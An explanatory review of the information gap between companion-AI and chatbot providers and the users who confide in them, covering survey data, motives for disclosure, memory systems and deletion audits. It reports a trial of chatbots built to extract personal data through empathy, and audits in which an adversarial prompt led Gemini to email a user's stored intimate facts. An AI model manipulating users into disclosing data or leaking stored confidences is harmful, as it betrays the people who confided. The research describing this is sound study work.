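# Informational asymmetry between companion AIs and the users who confide in them

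## What is the information gap between a companion AI and its user?

People tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses, debts and fears. The provider, the company that runs the chatbot and holds the conversations, ends up with a detailed record, while the user knows little about what is in it, what the provider concludes from it or why the provider keeps it. This difference in knowledge is the information gap. A companion AI is a chatbot that its maker designs, or its user adopts, for an ongoing personal relationship. Examples include Replika, an app that gives each user a customisable friend or partner, and the characters on the app Character.AI. Many people also confide in assistants, which are general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Both companions and assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from vast quantities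 of text to produce fluent replies.

In practice the two kinds of product overlap. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of digital companionship, traces such companionship to features that chatbots share however they are marketed, such as personalised replies and constant availability. Claypool (2026), in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, writes that when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and OpenAI gave paying customers access to it again. The two kinds of product become more alike when assistants have memory, which here means information about a user that a system keeps and reuses across conversations, as saved entries, summaries or a searchable chat history. Chiu and Foote (2026), who interviewed fifteen users of companion apps in early 2025, found that people were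 more guarded with ChatGPT partly because the companion apps remembered them. Users have less reason to be more guarded with an assistant that also remembers them.

### How many people confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many US adults confide in AI depend heavily on what the survey asks. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Emotional support is twice as common among younger adults, as the title of Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) indicates. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May 2026 survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of internet-using US adults as "AI companion users". That label covers anyone who had used a language model in the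 previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Of these users, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. They make up about one in ten internet-using adults, close to Pew's figure for emotional support.

People also confide in chatbots that few of them would call companions. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that in June 2026, 34% of US adults said they used chatbots for health reasons, and 18% said they did so to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Claypool cites a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense in which nearly three quarters of 13- to 17-year-olds had used a companion product, and about a third had discussed a serious matter with one instead of with a person.

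Figures from outside the United States are scarce. *I Like You Better Than People* (Kim, 2026), a Korean news report, cites a recruitment site's survey in which 70% of 1,110 young jobseekers had confided in generative AI, but this sample doesn't represent the country. Even estimates of overall use conflict. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 49% of US adults had ever used a chatbot, whereas *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% had used a language model in the past week. Weekly use can't exceed lifetime use, so differences in sampling and wording probably account for much of the gap. For confiding, one US adult in ten is a reasonable working figure, though a low one if health questions count.

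Maya, an invented user, is 43, and her husband moved out in the spring. Most nights she opens a companion app and talks to Theo, a persona she named. A persona is the character or voice that the user talks to, as distinct from the provider behind it. Over three months she tells Theo about the divorce, the argument over where their son will live, and two credit cards she can no longer pay down. She also says that she has started drinking again after four years sober, which neither her sister nor her lawyer knows. Theo's replies are warm and refer back to earlier nights. Maya pays a monthly subscription and has not opened the terms of service since she accepted them on the first evening.

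### Three things the provider knows better

Economists use the term information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows much more than the other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) gave the economics prize to George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz for their work on it. For example, borrowers know more than lenders about whether they will repay, and insurance customers know more than insurers about their own risk of accident. Akerlof showed that when sellers know more than buyers about quality, a market can shrink until mostly the worst goods are left. The same reasoning would apply to confidentiality. If Maya cannot tell a provider that guards her conversations from one that exploits them, she has no reason to pay extra for the careful one, and providers are not rewarded for being careful. Spence's work suggests that the better-informed side can address this by paying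 for a credible signal of quality, and an independent audit of what a system remembers might serve as one.

An insurer has to get customers to reveal what they know, for instance by offering a lower premium to those who accept a higher deductible and seeing who takes it. Companion AI is unusual because Maya reveals her private knowledge to the provider just by using the product, and she learns none of the provider's private knowledge in return.

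The provider knows three kinds of things that Maya does not, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. The first kind is about Maya herself. She knows her own life far better than any company does, but the provider has a word-for-word transcript, the time of every message, and many other users' conversations to compare with hers. From these it can infer things she never stated, such as that she drinks after calls from her husband's lawyer or that she is unlikely to cancel a subscription in a bad week. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the policies of six romantic AI platforms, relays a concern from earlier research about "extreme information asymmetry", in which providers gather intimate behavioural data that they can combine into profiles. This concern is about what providers are able to do, and it does not establish that a given company builds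 such profiles.

Maya can scroll through her chats, and perhaps through a list of saved memories, but she cannot tell whether the list is complete or what the provider has inferred from it. Deleting an entry may not remove the information everywhere. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, distinguish an application's memory feature, which users can picture as a place to view and remove things, from what a model memorises in training, which is held in parameters that users cannot inspect. In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), nine of 21 participants wanted to know who could access their data, and five wanted to see what the tools stored, trained on or inferred. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) describes people who come to regard their chats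 as something like a diary and then ask which of the company's staff can read them.

Maya knows least about what the provider has built the system to achieve and how it earns money from her. Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against these products, argues that the business rewards companies for maximising the number of users, the time they spend and the amount of sensitive information they divulge. An incentive is weaker evidence of a system's purpose than a design document, but users seldom get to see design documents. Published policies help only a little. Zhan and colleagues found that Replika and the Chinese app Maoxiang list marketing among their purposes for user data, while Grok, xAI's chatbot with a companion mode, rules it out. Other platforms do not mention marketing, so their users cannot tell whether it happens. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of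 companion apps, reports that Linky and Nomi reserve the right to use data for "any purpose", which leaves users unable to tell how their data is actually used. Governments also lack information about AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists training data, safety problems during development and internal test results among the things that developers know and policymakers often do not.

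### One voice, two parties

Maya hears only from Theo, but whatever she types also goes to the company that provides the app, and the two call for different kinds of caution. Research on social media distinguishes horizontal privacy, which concerns what other people, such as friends or colleagues, will learn and think, from vertical privacy, which concerns what institutions, such as companies or governments, will collect and do. Chiu and Foote take this distinction from the communication scholar Philipp Masur and apply it to companion apps, with the persona on the horizontal axis and the provider on the vertical one.

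On a social network, the friend and the platform are separate, and a user can trust one while distrusting the other. Chiu and Foote argue that with a companion AI, the partner and the data-collecting system share a single channel. Maya cannot tell Theo something and keep it from the provider, because the provider creates and runs Theo. Most of their interviewees understood this. They tended to trust the companion and doubt the company, and several used false names or withheld photographs. Fifteen interviewees, ten of them mainly Replika users, are too few to show how common such caution is, but the Elon University survey found a similar pattern in a larger sample. Of its companion users, 73% agreed that they were open and honest with AI, while 31% had "complete" or "a lot" of trust that the conversations were private. Even if everyone in the 31% was also in the 73%, at least 42% were open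 without much trust in confidentiality. Many users know that a company is there and confide anyway, so the gap is not simply ignorance of the company's presence. These users also cannot find out what happens after they confide.

Users who confide in a companion AI give up the reciprocity that confidences between people usually have. If Maya had told her sister about the relapse instead, her sister would probably have confided something of her own at some point, and each would have a reason to be careful with the other. Theo can produce a story about a hard year, but nobody has risked anything by telling it. Chiu and Foote call the result "simulated co-ownership", in which the user treats the secret as shared property though the persona cannot take on a co-owner's obligations.

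A sister also forgets details, and a bad month can seem less serious when she retells it. Chiu and Foote contrast this with the precise and persistent memory of an AI, but what the persona can recall may differ from what the provider has stored. A persona's recall can fail, and some interviewees worried more about a platform losing their companion's memories than about it gathering too much. If Theo one day loses track of the son's name, Maya may suppose that the rest is gone too, even though the provider could still have a complete transcript.

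When Maya confides in her sister, she is talking to one person she knows. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* that an AI agent can store and analyse what it hears indefinitely, and that third parties such as the company behind it may also have access. Her sister also has a reputation to lose. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees observed that a person who passes on a friend's secrets will lose the friend. Others felt safer with a bot because it knows nobody in their circle and cannot gossip. They are right that Theo will not tell Maya's sister about the drinking. A provider has a reputation too, but Maya can punish a betrayal only if she learns of it and can trace it to her own conversations.

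A companion AI differs less from a therapist than from a sister, because therapists also disclose little about themselves and keep notes. Therapists' professional duties of confidence make up for this imbalance, and some legal scholars would place companion AI providers under a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the benefit of the person who trusted them.

### When a flow of information is out of place

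None of this makes it wrong for Maya to talk or for a system to remember. To separate harmless uses of a confidence from harmful ones, much of the research relies on contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where someone shared it. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes these norms by five parameters: the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it is passed on, such as confidentiality. A change in any one of them can turn a proper flow into a violation. In an example close to Maya's case, Nissenbaum notes that we feel angry when a good friend tells others the details of our troubled marriage, even though we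 told the friend freely. Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy, since plenty of sharing is appropriate. It also requires more than consent, since a user may have accepted a practice that still breaks the norms of the setting.

KC and colleagues apply the theory to chatbot memory. In their example, a user mentions a medical condition while seeking health advice, and the system later draws on it when drafting an email to a colleague. Similarly, Maya might ask the app for a note to her manager about a missed day and get a draft that alludes to her recovery. The provider may have collected the fact lawfully, and Maya may have switched on the memory feature herself, but the problem is that the fact moved from one setting to another. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) calls memory in assistants a temporal version of the same problem, because the information moves from one occasion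 to a later one.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply to inferences. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that govern a piece of raw data also cover what an analyst derives from it, and the answer is not obvious when a system infers something about Maya's drinking from the hours at which she writes. The theory also relies on established norms, and confiding in a companion AI is too new to have many. Maya may apply the norms of friendship while the provider applies those of a software contract. For such cases, Register and colleagues recommend a test Nissenbaum devised, which asks how a new flow of information affects the purposes of the setting and the interests of the people in it. Recalling the relapse to make tonight's reply more careful would plausibly pass, but using it to choose the evening on which to offer Maya a more expensive subscription would not.

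## Why do people tell chatbots what they tell no one else?

Maya had told nobody about the drinking before she told Theo. Psychologists call this self-disclosure, or sharing personal information about oneself, and have long studied it as the way relationships grow. Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973, holds that a relationship deepens as people disclose more subjects and more intimate ones. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* summarizes the theory as placing painful emotions such as fear in the deepest layer. Researchers extended such theories to machines after Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know they are dealing with a machine.

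According to that explanation, Maya confides in Theo because Theo resembles a friend. But much of the evidence concerns people who tell a chatbot more because it is not a person.

### Nobody there to judge

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 adults to recall a recent emotional experience and choose to share it with either a chatbot or a human stranger. In each of three studies, between 63% and 76% chose the chatbot. Participants expected it to be far less judgemental than the stranger and slightly more confidential, but also less supportive. Expected support best predicted their choice, followed closely by expected judgement. Expected confidentiality was the weakest of the four predictors, so people may open up more in response to non-judgemental replies than to promises of privacy.

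Some of the fear of judgement was misplaced. In two of the studies, participants then chatted by text for five minutes with an assigned partner. Those who got a human afterwards rated people as less judgemental by 1.23 points, nearly as much as the 1.32-point advantage that participants had expected the chatbot to have. The chatbot's rating also improved after a conversation, by 0.52 points, so it kept a smaller lead. The human partners were strangers told to be supportive, whereas Maya's alternative is a sister who has opinions about her drinking.

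Smaller studies find the same motive. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of health apps, participants told a diary chatbot about anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative, and one felt comfortable "because it is not an actual person". *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a short review, cites an experiment in which people were more willing to disclose shame to a disembodied voice than to an embodied agent or a human interviewer. People might therefore tell a more lifelike companion less about things they are ashamed of.

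Users also feel anonymous. Chiu and Foote found that some of their interviewees treated typed text as untraceable and a photograph of their face as identifying. But text can also identify them. Maya's messages, for example, name her son and describe her divorce. Because the exchange felt private, participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) told chatbots things they would not tell a person. The paper calls that privacy illusory because the confidentiality laws that bind licensed clinicians do not cover chatbots. Some participants switched to temporary chats or to a service that needed no account, but they still had to rely on the company's controls.

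Availability matters too, though the evidence for it is thinner. Maya writes at night, when her sister is asleep. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people often lack human support when they are distressed, such as late at night or just after a quarrel, and that they may not want to burden even a friend who is awake. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees and a user of the diary chatbot both said they didn't want to burden others. These are self-reports, and none of these studies restricted a chatbot's hours to see whether people confided less.

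### Being answered in kind

Between people, disclosure is usually reciprocal. *Personally speaking*, a study of conversational assistants, defines reciprocity as answering a disclosure with one of equal intimacy. A persona can imitate this by "sharing" first. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites experiments from 2000 and 2020 in which people disclosed more after a machine told them something about itself, but adds that the benefit depends on the machine's story being relevant and appropriate. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites a case where even deep reciprocal disclosure by a chatbot failed to create intimacy. If Theo invents a relapse of its own, Maya may open up or find it absurd.

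Most of this research asks people what they would disclose or remember disclosing. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, measured what they gave away. They randomly assigned 502 participants to chatbots of four kinds:

- an ordinary chatbot;
- one that asked outright for personal data;
- one that helped with the user's request and then asked;
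- one that surrounded its questions with empathy, reassurance about confidentiality and short stories of other people's experiences.

More than 90% of people who used one of the three data-seeking chatbots disclosed personal data, compared with 24% of people who could volunteer it on a form.

The two blunter chatbots collected the most, and the empathic one collected more than the ordinary one. But the blunter ones made people more wary. Participants voiced discomfort in about a third of conversations with the chatbot that asked outright and in none with the empathic one, although the empathic chatbot and both blunter ones asked about equally often. The researchers confirmed false details from 40 participants, of whom 33 had talked to a blunter chatbot and four to the empathic one. People trusted the empathic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one. The trial can't separate the effect of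 the stories from that of the sympathy, because the same chatbot used both. The most common disclosures were also mild, such as age, hobbies and country, and a single session with a stranger's chatbot is very different from Maya's three months.

For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 US users in the summer of 2025. They advertised the study without mentioning privacy, to avoid attracting people who already worried about it, and accepted only people who had at some point perceived empathy from a chatbot. Participants described five components of empathy: understanding, resonating (feeling what the other person feels), caring, expressing and helping. Most thought that chatbots could not resonate or care, and almost all regarded the empathy they received as a simulation.

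Participants disclosed anyway, and almost all reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathic, including details of grief and trauma. They attributed this mainly to being understood and having their feelings acknowledged. They disagreed about whether a chatbot's artificiality made disclosure easier. One felt less embarrassed because the listener was a computer program, while another would not discuss trauma with anything that seemed robotic. Sympathy could also backfire when it replaced help, and one participant felt manipulated when a chatbot soothed their irritation without fixing the error that had caused it. A few assumed that makers of an empathic chatbot would protect their data better, but a warm tone doesn't guarantee that. If Cao and colleagues are right, a notice reminding Maya that Theo is software would change little, since she already knows that.

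People also confide in chatbots because a chatbot gives better answers when it knows more. Maya's question about sleep gets generic advice until she mentions her drinking. One of Cao and colleagues' participants was willing to give "more context" to a chatbot that had recognised why they felt as they did, and Chiu and Foote's interviewees saw vulnerable disclosures as a way to get better conversations. *LLMs for health* (2026), a survey about sensitive health topics, found that willingness to disclose was more strongly associated with perceived benefits than with perceived risks (absolute coefficients of 0.38 and 0.15). This suggests that people give more weight to the help they expect than to the risk, though the survey measured willingness to disclose rather than actual disclosure.

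### What the maker designs and what the user brings

Providers decide whether a persona has a name and a voice, remembers earlier conversations, asks follow-up questions, validates feelings or promises secrecy. Register and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to make chatbots humanlike because trusting users engage more, and that designers can add "dark patterns", interface tricks that steer people into revealing more than they intended. The trial by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues is the best evidence that such choices matter by themselves, because it randomly assigned participants to different chatbots. Memory probably matters too, but the evidence comes from interviews by Chiu and Foote, in which several participants said a companion's recall and emotional tone led them to share more than they had planned.

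Users come to chatbots with a fear of judgement, a reluctance to burden friends and expectations of the machine. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants who had chosen the chatbot and got it reported more empathy from it than participants who had wanted a human and got the chatbot. Yet when the researchers used a language model to score the chatbot's replies, they found no difference in empathy between the two groups, so part of the empathy that people feel comes from what they expected. But Register and colleagues cite studies in which unease about humanlike machines made people disclose less, and they call their own prediction of rising disclosure tentative.

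### Knowing that the company is there

Chiu and Foote interviewed fifteen people aged 18 to 44 by video call, recruited through a research panel and a Replika forum, about what they shared with their companions, what they held back and who they thought owned it. Many had started with trivial subjects and moved on to health, family or money as the companion came to seem more human. Most set some limit on what they shared, and one described the secrets they shared as "medium range". Their attitudes to the companies ranged from studying the privacy rules carefully, to trusting the provider to behave "wisely and prudently", to indifference. All were current users, so the study leaves out people who had quit over privacy, and interviewees may have misremembered or exaggerated their caution.

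*Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* describes when users worry. Azam, Karim and Das searched 79 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, for terms such as "privacy" and "delete data", and collected 2,909 posts from the year to November 2025. They found four patterns, arranged by stage of use. At sign-up, people objected to demands for identity documents, selfies or access to their email, which seemed excessive for talking to an imaginary character. As the chats became intimate, users came to see the record itself as sensitive, and one compared stored memories to "surveillance in my home when I am talking to my friends". Users then tried to infer what the company was doing from badges and policy wording, and took contradictions as signs that it was watching them. Those who tried to leave complained that deletion seemed incomplete, or that a companion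 they had archived kept sending notifications.

The researchers found these posts by searching for privacy terms, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common these worries are. They also drew the stages from different people's posts rather than following anyone over time. Still, the posts suggest that users resist handing over a passport on the first day and recognise only months later that their conversations were more sensitive than the passport.

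Chiu and Foote favour the explanation that people who know about the company behind a chatbot still confide in it because they judge certain, immediate comfort to be worth a vague future risk. The false names and withheld photographs fit this explanation. So does a participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* who used Claude for nearly everything to do with mental health because they thought Anthropic protected data better than OpenAI. But *Beyond PII* (2025) cites research in which many users misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting data would do, and few used the privacy controls at all. Users with such misunderstandings are misjudging the risk they weigh against the comfort.

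Resignation is another part of the explanation. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees did not "really care too much" about their data, and others doubted that deleting a chat really erased it. Register and colleagues describe privacy fatigue, in which people who feel overwhelmed by managing their privacy give up and withhold less. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that most of their participants did nothing to protect themselves. Resignation explains why people withhold less, but not why they want to confide.

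The third possibility is that the relationship may draw people's attention away from the company behind the chatbot, even though nearly all of these interviewees could say what they were talking to. A participant in Cao and colleagues' study thought that an empathic chatbot makes people give identifying details "without even knowing it", and a few others avoided voice conversations because they got carried away in them. The trial also supports this, because similar numbers of requests felt less risky when they came with sympathy.

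Most plausibly, users roughly weigh what they give up against what they get when they adopt a companion, then stop thinking about it in the middle of a conversation. An experiment could test this. If people are making a considered trade, accurate information at sign-up should change what they disclose. If the relationship distracts them, a reminder should work only when it arrives as they are about to confide, which is where Chiu and Foote would put one. If they are resigned, neither the information nor the reminder should have much effect. The experiment would need to record users' messages as well as their opinions. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025) measured disclosure in both ways and found that it strengthens the link between companionship use and lower well-being.

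### From a task to a confidence

Maya sought out a companion app, but other people start confiding in an assistant after asking it for help with something else. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* gives the example of a worker who wants help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. The assistant responds to the feeling as well as the email, the worker finds this rewarding, and the next conversation turns personal sooner. The paper compares this to the way friendships form at work. It puts emotional support at about 3% of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude, which is still a very large number of conversations.

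The evidence that people end up with AI companions by accident comes from an analysis of posts in a Reddit community about AI companionship. Most people who post there have a companion, so their accounts cannot show how often asking a chatbot for help with a task such as writing an email leads to confiding in it.

An experiment that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI comes closer to answering this question. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

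| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The open-ended group most resembles everyday use. Only about a tenth of its conversations counted as emotional support, yet its preference for AI rose almost as much as that of the group with personal topics. The non-personal group barely changed. Using an assistant for tasks does not seem to be enough to make people want to confide in it, but occasional personal exchanges may be. The study recorded stated preferences and did not track whom participants later confided in. The analysis also covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who chatted daily for a month may have liked it more than those who dropped out.

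Someone who drifts into confiding in an assistant may never decide to do it. Maya accepted her app's terms knowing that she meant to talk to it about her life, but someone who started using an assistant for spreadsheets last year accepted the terms with that work in mind, and has no obvious occasion to reconsider them when they start talking about their marriage.

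## What does the system keep and infer, and how much can the user see?

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If Theo asks Maya on Tuesday how Monday's call with her lawyer went, the app must have stored something about the call and added it to the text the model receives before it replies. Maya can find out only part of what the app stored.

### How a chatbot remembers

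Each time Maya sends a message, the app sends the model the whole conversation so far. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so apps drop or condense the older parts of a very long chat. Apps carry information into a new conversation through saved entries, summaries, retrieval from old chats or a mixture of these.

A saved entry is a short note about the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT writes one. During a conversation, the model can call a tool named "bio" with a sentence about the user, for instance that she is preparing for a job interview, and the system saves that sentence to her account.

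A summary draws on many conversations at once. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, ChatGPT gained saved entries in April 2024 and, a year later, a background process that reviews old chats and selects what to remember. The June update made that process the basis of ChatGPT's memory. The process also revises its earlier notes, so a note about a trip planned for July later becomes a note that the user took the trip.

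Retrieval leaves old chats unchanged and searches them when they seem relevant. Typically, the system converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings, and picks the passages whose lists are closest to that of the new message. When the programmer Simon Willison examined Claude's memory in September 2025, it was only two search tools that the model could call. Anthropic later added a summary that it refreshed every 24 hours, and has since replaced the summary for most users with topics that Claude saves during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

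Suppose Maya writes "Bad night again." Her app might then put together the model's input like this:

1. the provider's instructions about who Theo is and how he talks;
2. saved entries about Maya, or a summary of her;
3. passages from earlier chats about bad nights;
4. tonight's conversation, ending with her new message.

The model uses all four to produce Theo's reply, but Maya sees only the last. The order is illustrative, because companies do not publish details of their memory systems. Replika says only that its memory has layers, with some memories visible to users in a tab and others held in a "deeper system" that draws on patterns in the whole conversation history and gradually builds a picture of the user's personality.

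### What ChatGPT saved about real users

Dash and colleagues recruited regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data under EU data protection law and donated it. Of the 80 people whose data they analysed, 65 had a total of 2,050 memory entries. To identify the entries users had asked for, the researchers searched the message before each one for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". Only 84 entries (4%) followed such a request, and ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted.

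OpenAI's help pages are inconsistent about what counts as a saved memory. *How does “Reference saved memories” work* describes saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". *Memory in ChatGPT* also includes details that ChatGPT saves because they seem useful. In the donated accounts, memories that ChatGPT saved without being asked were more than twenty times as common as those users had requested.

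Dash and colleagues also found psychological information in 52% of entries, but they defined it broadly, as anything about a user's emotions, desires, intentions, beliefs, knowledge or perceptions. Desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. Emotions appeared in 14% of them, or about 7% of all entries. Some of the entries about emotions could have come from Maya's account, such as one recording that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless asked, yet 35% of participants had health information in memory.

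Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, ran a similar check on a larger group, people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their ChatGPT histories in February 2026. The histories contained 7,051 memory updates from 766 users. Zaman and Hoque searched for commands to remember in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found none before 95.36% of the updates. Two audits of different populations therefore found that ChatGPT, not the user, nearly always decided what to save.

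The health results of this second audit are harder to interpret. Zaman and Hoque used a language model as a classifier, and it labelled 41% of entries as health disclosures, but most of those recorded things like age, gender or occupation. It also gave 82% of all entries the lowest risk score, which was meant for text containing no personal health data. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 1,608 entries must have received both the health label and the lowest score. The true share of health disclosures could be anywhere from 18% to 41%, depending on which of the two is right. Dash and colleagues, who used the narrower legal definition of health data, found it in about 4% of entries.

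Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing complaints into lasting traits. Someone who asks once about a cough may end up with an entry recording "a persistent dry cough". The paper gives examples of this but does not count how often it happened. It also claims that memory disproportionately retains high-risk diagnoses, but its figures do not support that. High-risk material made up 3.6% of both conversations and memory entries, and symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory. Still, 135 entries concerned stigmatised matters such as mental illness, sexual health or substance use, and a single entry about her drinking would be enough to worry Maya.

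Both audits describe ChatGPT's older list of saved entries. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 ChatGPT showed users a summary by default, and that its data export no longer seemed to contain memory entries. If so, nobody can repeat either audit on the current system. Anthropic says its exports do include Claude's memory.

### Planting facts to find hidden memory

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested the memory of AI products in *FORGETMENOT* by chatting with them as invented users. They created two people, each with 83 personal attributes, including a passport number, a favourite food and a history of self-harm. In June and July 2026 they opened free accounts for these people with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Replika and Microsoft Copilot. A program then played each person, mentioning the facts while asking for help with everyday tasks. In one version, the user never asked the product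 to remember anything. In another, the user pasted in a text, such as an email, that contained the facts alongside words like "remember".

Invented facts let the researchers trace a disclosure to its source. A chatbot that tells a user her mother's maiden name is Smith may have guessed. But if researchers mention a rare, made-up surname in one chat and it appears in a new chat where nobody has typed it, the system must have kept it. Security researchers call such planted values canaries. They are much weaker evidence when the answer is easy to guess, as with gender or relationship status. The audit used unusual values and combinations to reduce this problem, but it reports no control account, one asked the same questions without ever having been given the facts. A control would have shown how many correct answers were lucky guesses.

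Jarin and colleagues checked what each product had stored apart from the chats themselves. They deleted the chat history, then read the product's memory page, asked the product what it remembered in general, and asked about every attribute in turn. Later they deleted the saved memories too, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table gives the results for users who never asked the product to remember anything.

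| Product | Facts shown on the memory page | Facts recovered by asking about each one | Answers revealing the fact, before → after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 35% → 27% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 10% → 0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 25% → 24% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 10% → 1% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | about 26% → 13% |

The middle columns count how many of the 83 facts turned up. The last column gives the share of all answers that revealed the fact in question, which is lower because a product could reveal a fact in one attempt but not the next. Replika's 26% is calculated from the five-product average.

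On average, asking about each planted fact recovered 21 percentage points more of the facts than the memory page showed. The gap varied widely between products. Claude's page showed as many facts as the questions recovered, while Gemini's and Copilot's showed none. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a page where users can manage saved information, but the planted facts did not appear there. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's summary leaves out some details, including those that are "less relevant" or "unsuitable for the summary".

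Maya might try asking Theo directly. Replika's *Profile Information*, a help page, suggests the question "What do you know about me?" A general question like this got 42% of the facts out of Replika, compared with 48% for specific questions. The gap was wider for ChatGPT (31% compared with 71%) and Claude (6% compared with 25%). A chatbot generates its answer the same way it generates any other reply, so the answer may be incomplete or wrong. Copilot once said it did not have the user's birth date, then supplied it when the researchers rephrased the request.

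Pasting in text made the products store more. When the text included words like "remember", the share of facts stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. Claude stored none of the identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, in ordinary chats but half of those in pasted text. If Maya pasted in a letter in which her lawyer asked her to remember a court date, an assistant might treat the request as an instruction to itself and save other details from the letter.

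A stored fact can also reach somebody else. The researchers tested this only with Gemini, because it was the only one of the five products that would send an email by itself during the tests. They counted a disclosure when a planted fact appeared in the email that arrived but nowhere in the current chat, which left memory as the only likely source. This happened in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 facts were disclosed at least once, including a home address, a procedure after a miscarriage and drinking to the point of blackouts. The rate for identifiers was much lower, at 10%. The test assumed that an adversarial or careless prompt had triggered the disclosure, so it shows that stored facts can be disclosed this way, but not how often an ordinary email would contain a secret.

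All of these figures come from two fictional users with free accounts, who shared dozens of intimate facts over about a dozen chats each. Paid accounts may behave differently. Claude, for example, searches past chats only for paying users. The table may also partly describe systems that no longer exist, because OpenAI was extending its new memory to free users during the study that summer, and Anthropic has replaced Claude's memory system.

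### What deletion leaves behind

Gemini and Claude, which had the least information to withhold, also did best after full deletion. When asked directly, Gemini revealed nothing and Claude almost nothing. ChatGPT still gave the planted fact in 27% of its answers, and these facts included estrangement from parents, drug use and a bowel disease. Replika still disclosed facts that included self-harm and medical conditions.

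Deletion barely changed Copilot's answers when the facts had come up in ordinary chats, but when the facts had come from pasted text, it cut the share of answers revealing them from 33% to 2%. Copilot can evidently remove such facts, so a slow or unreliable deletion process seems more likely than a policy of keeping everything.

The audit's 48-hour wait may have been too short for ChatGPT to finish deleting, since OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems. The company allows itself up to 30 days to erase information remembered from past chats after a user turns that feature off, and it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The audit therefore shows that users could not rely on ChatGPT to forget within two days. Repeating it after five weeks would show whether ChatGPT forgets at all. The Gemini and Replika deletions are also hard to assess. Gemini's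 button for deleting all memories was missing, so the researchers could delete only its chats, and their paper gives no deletion steps for Replika.

A chatbot's silence about something a user told it does not prove that the provider has deleted the information. The data may remain in a log or backup that the model cannot search, or the product may still hold it but not disclose it. Outside tests can reveal a failure to delete data but cannot confirm that it was deleted.

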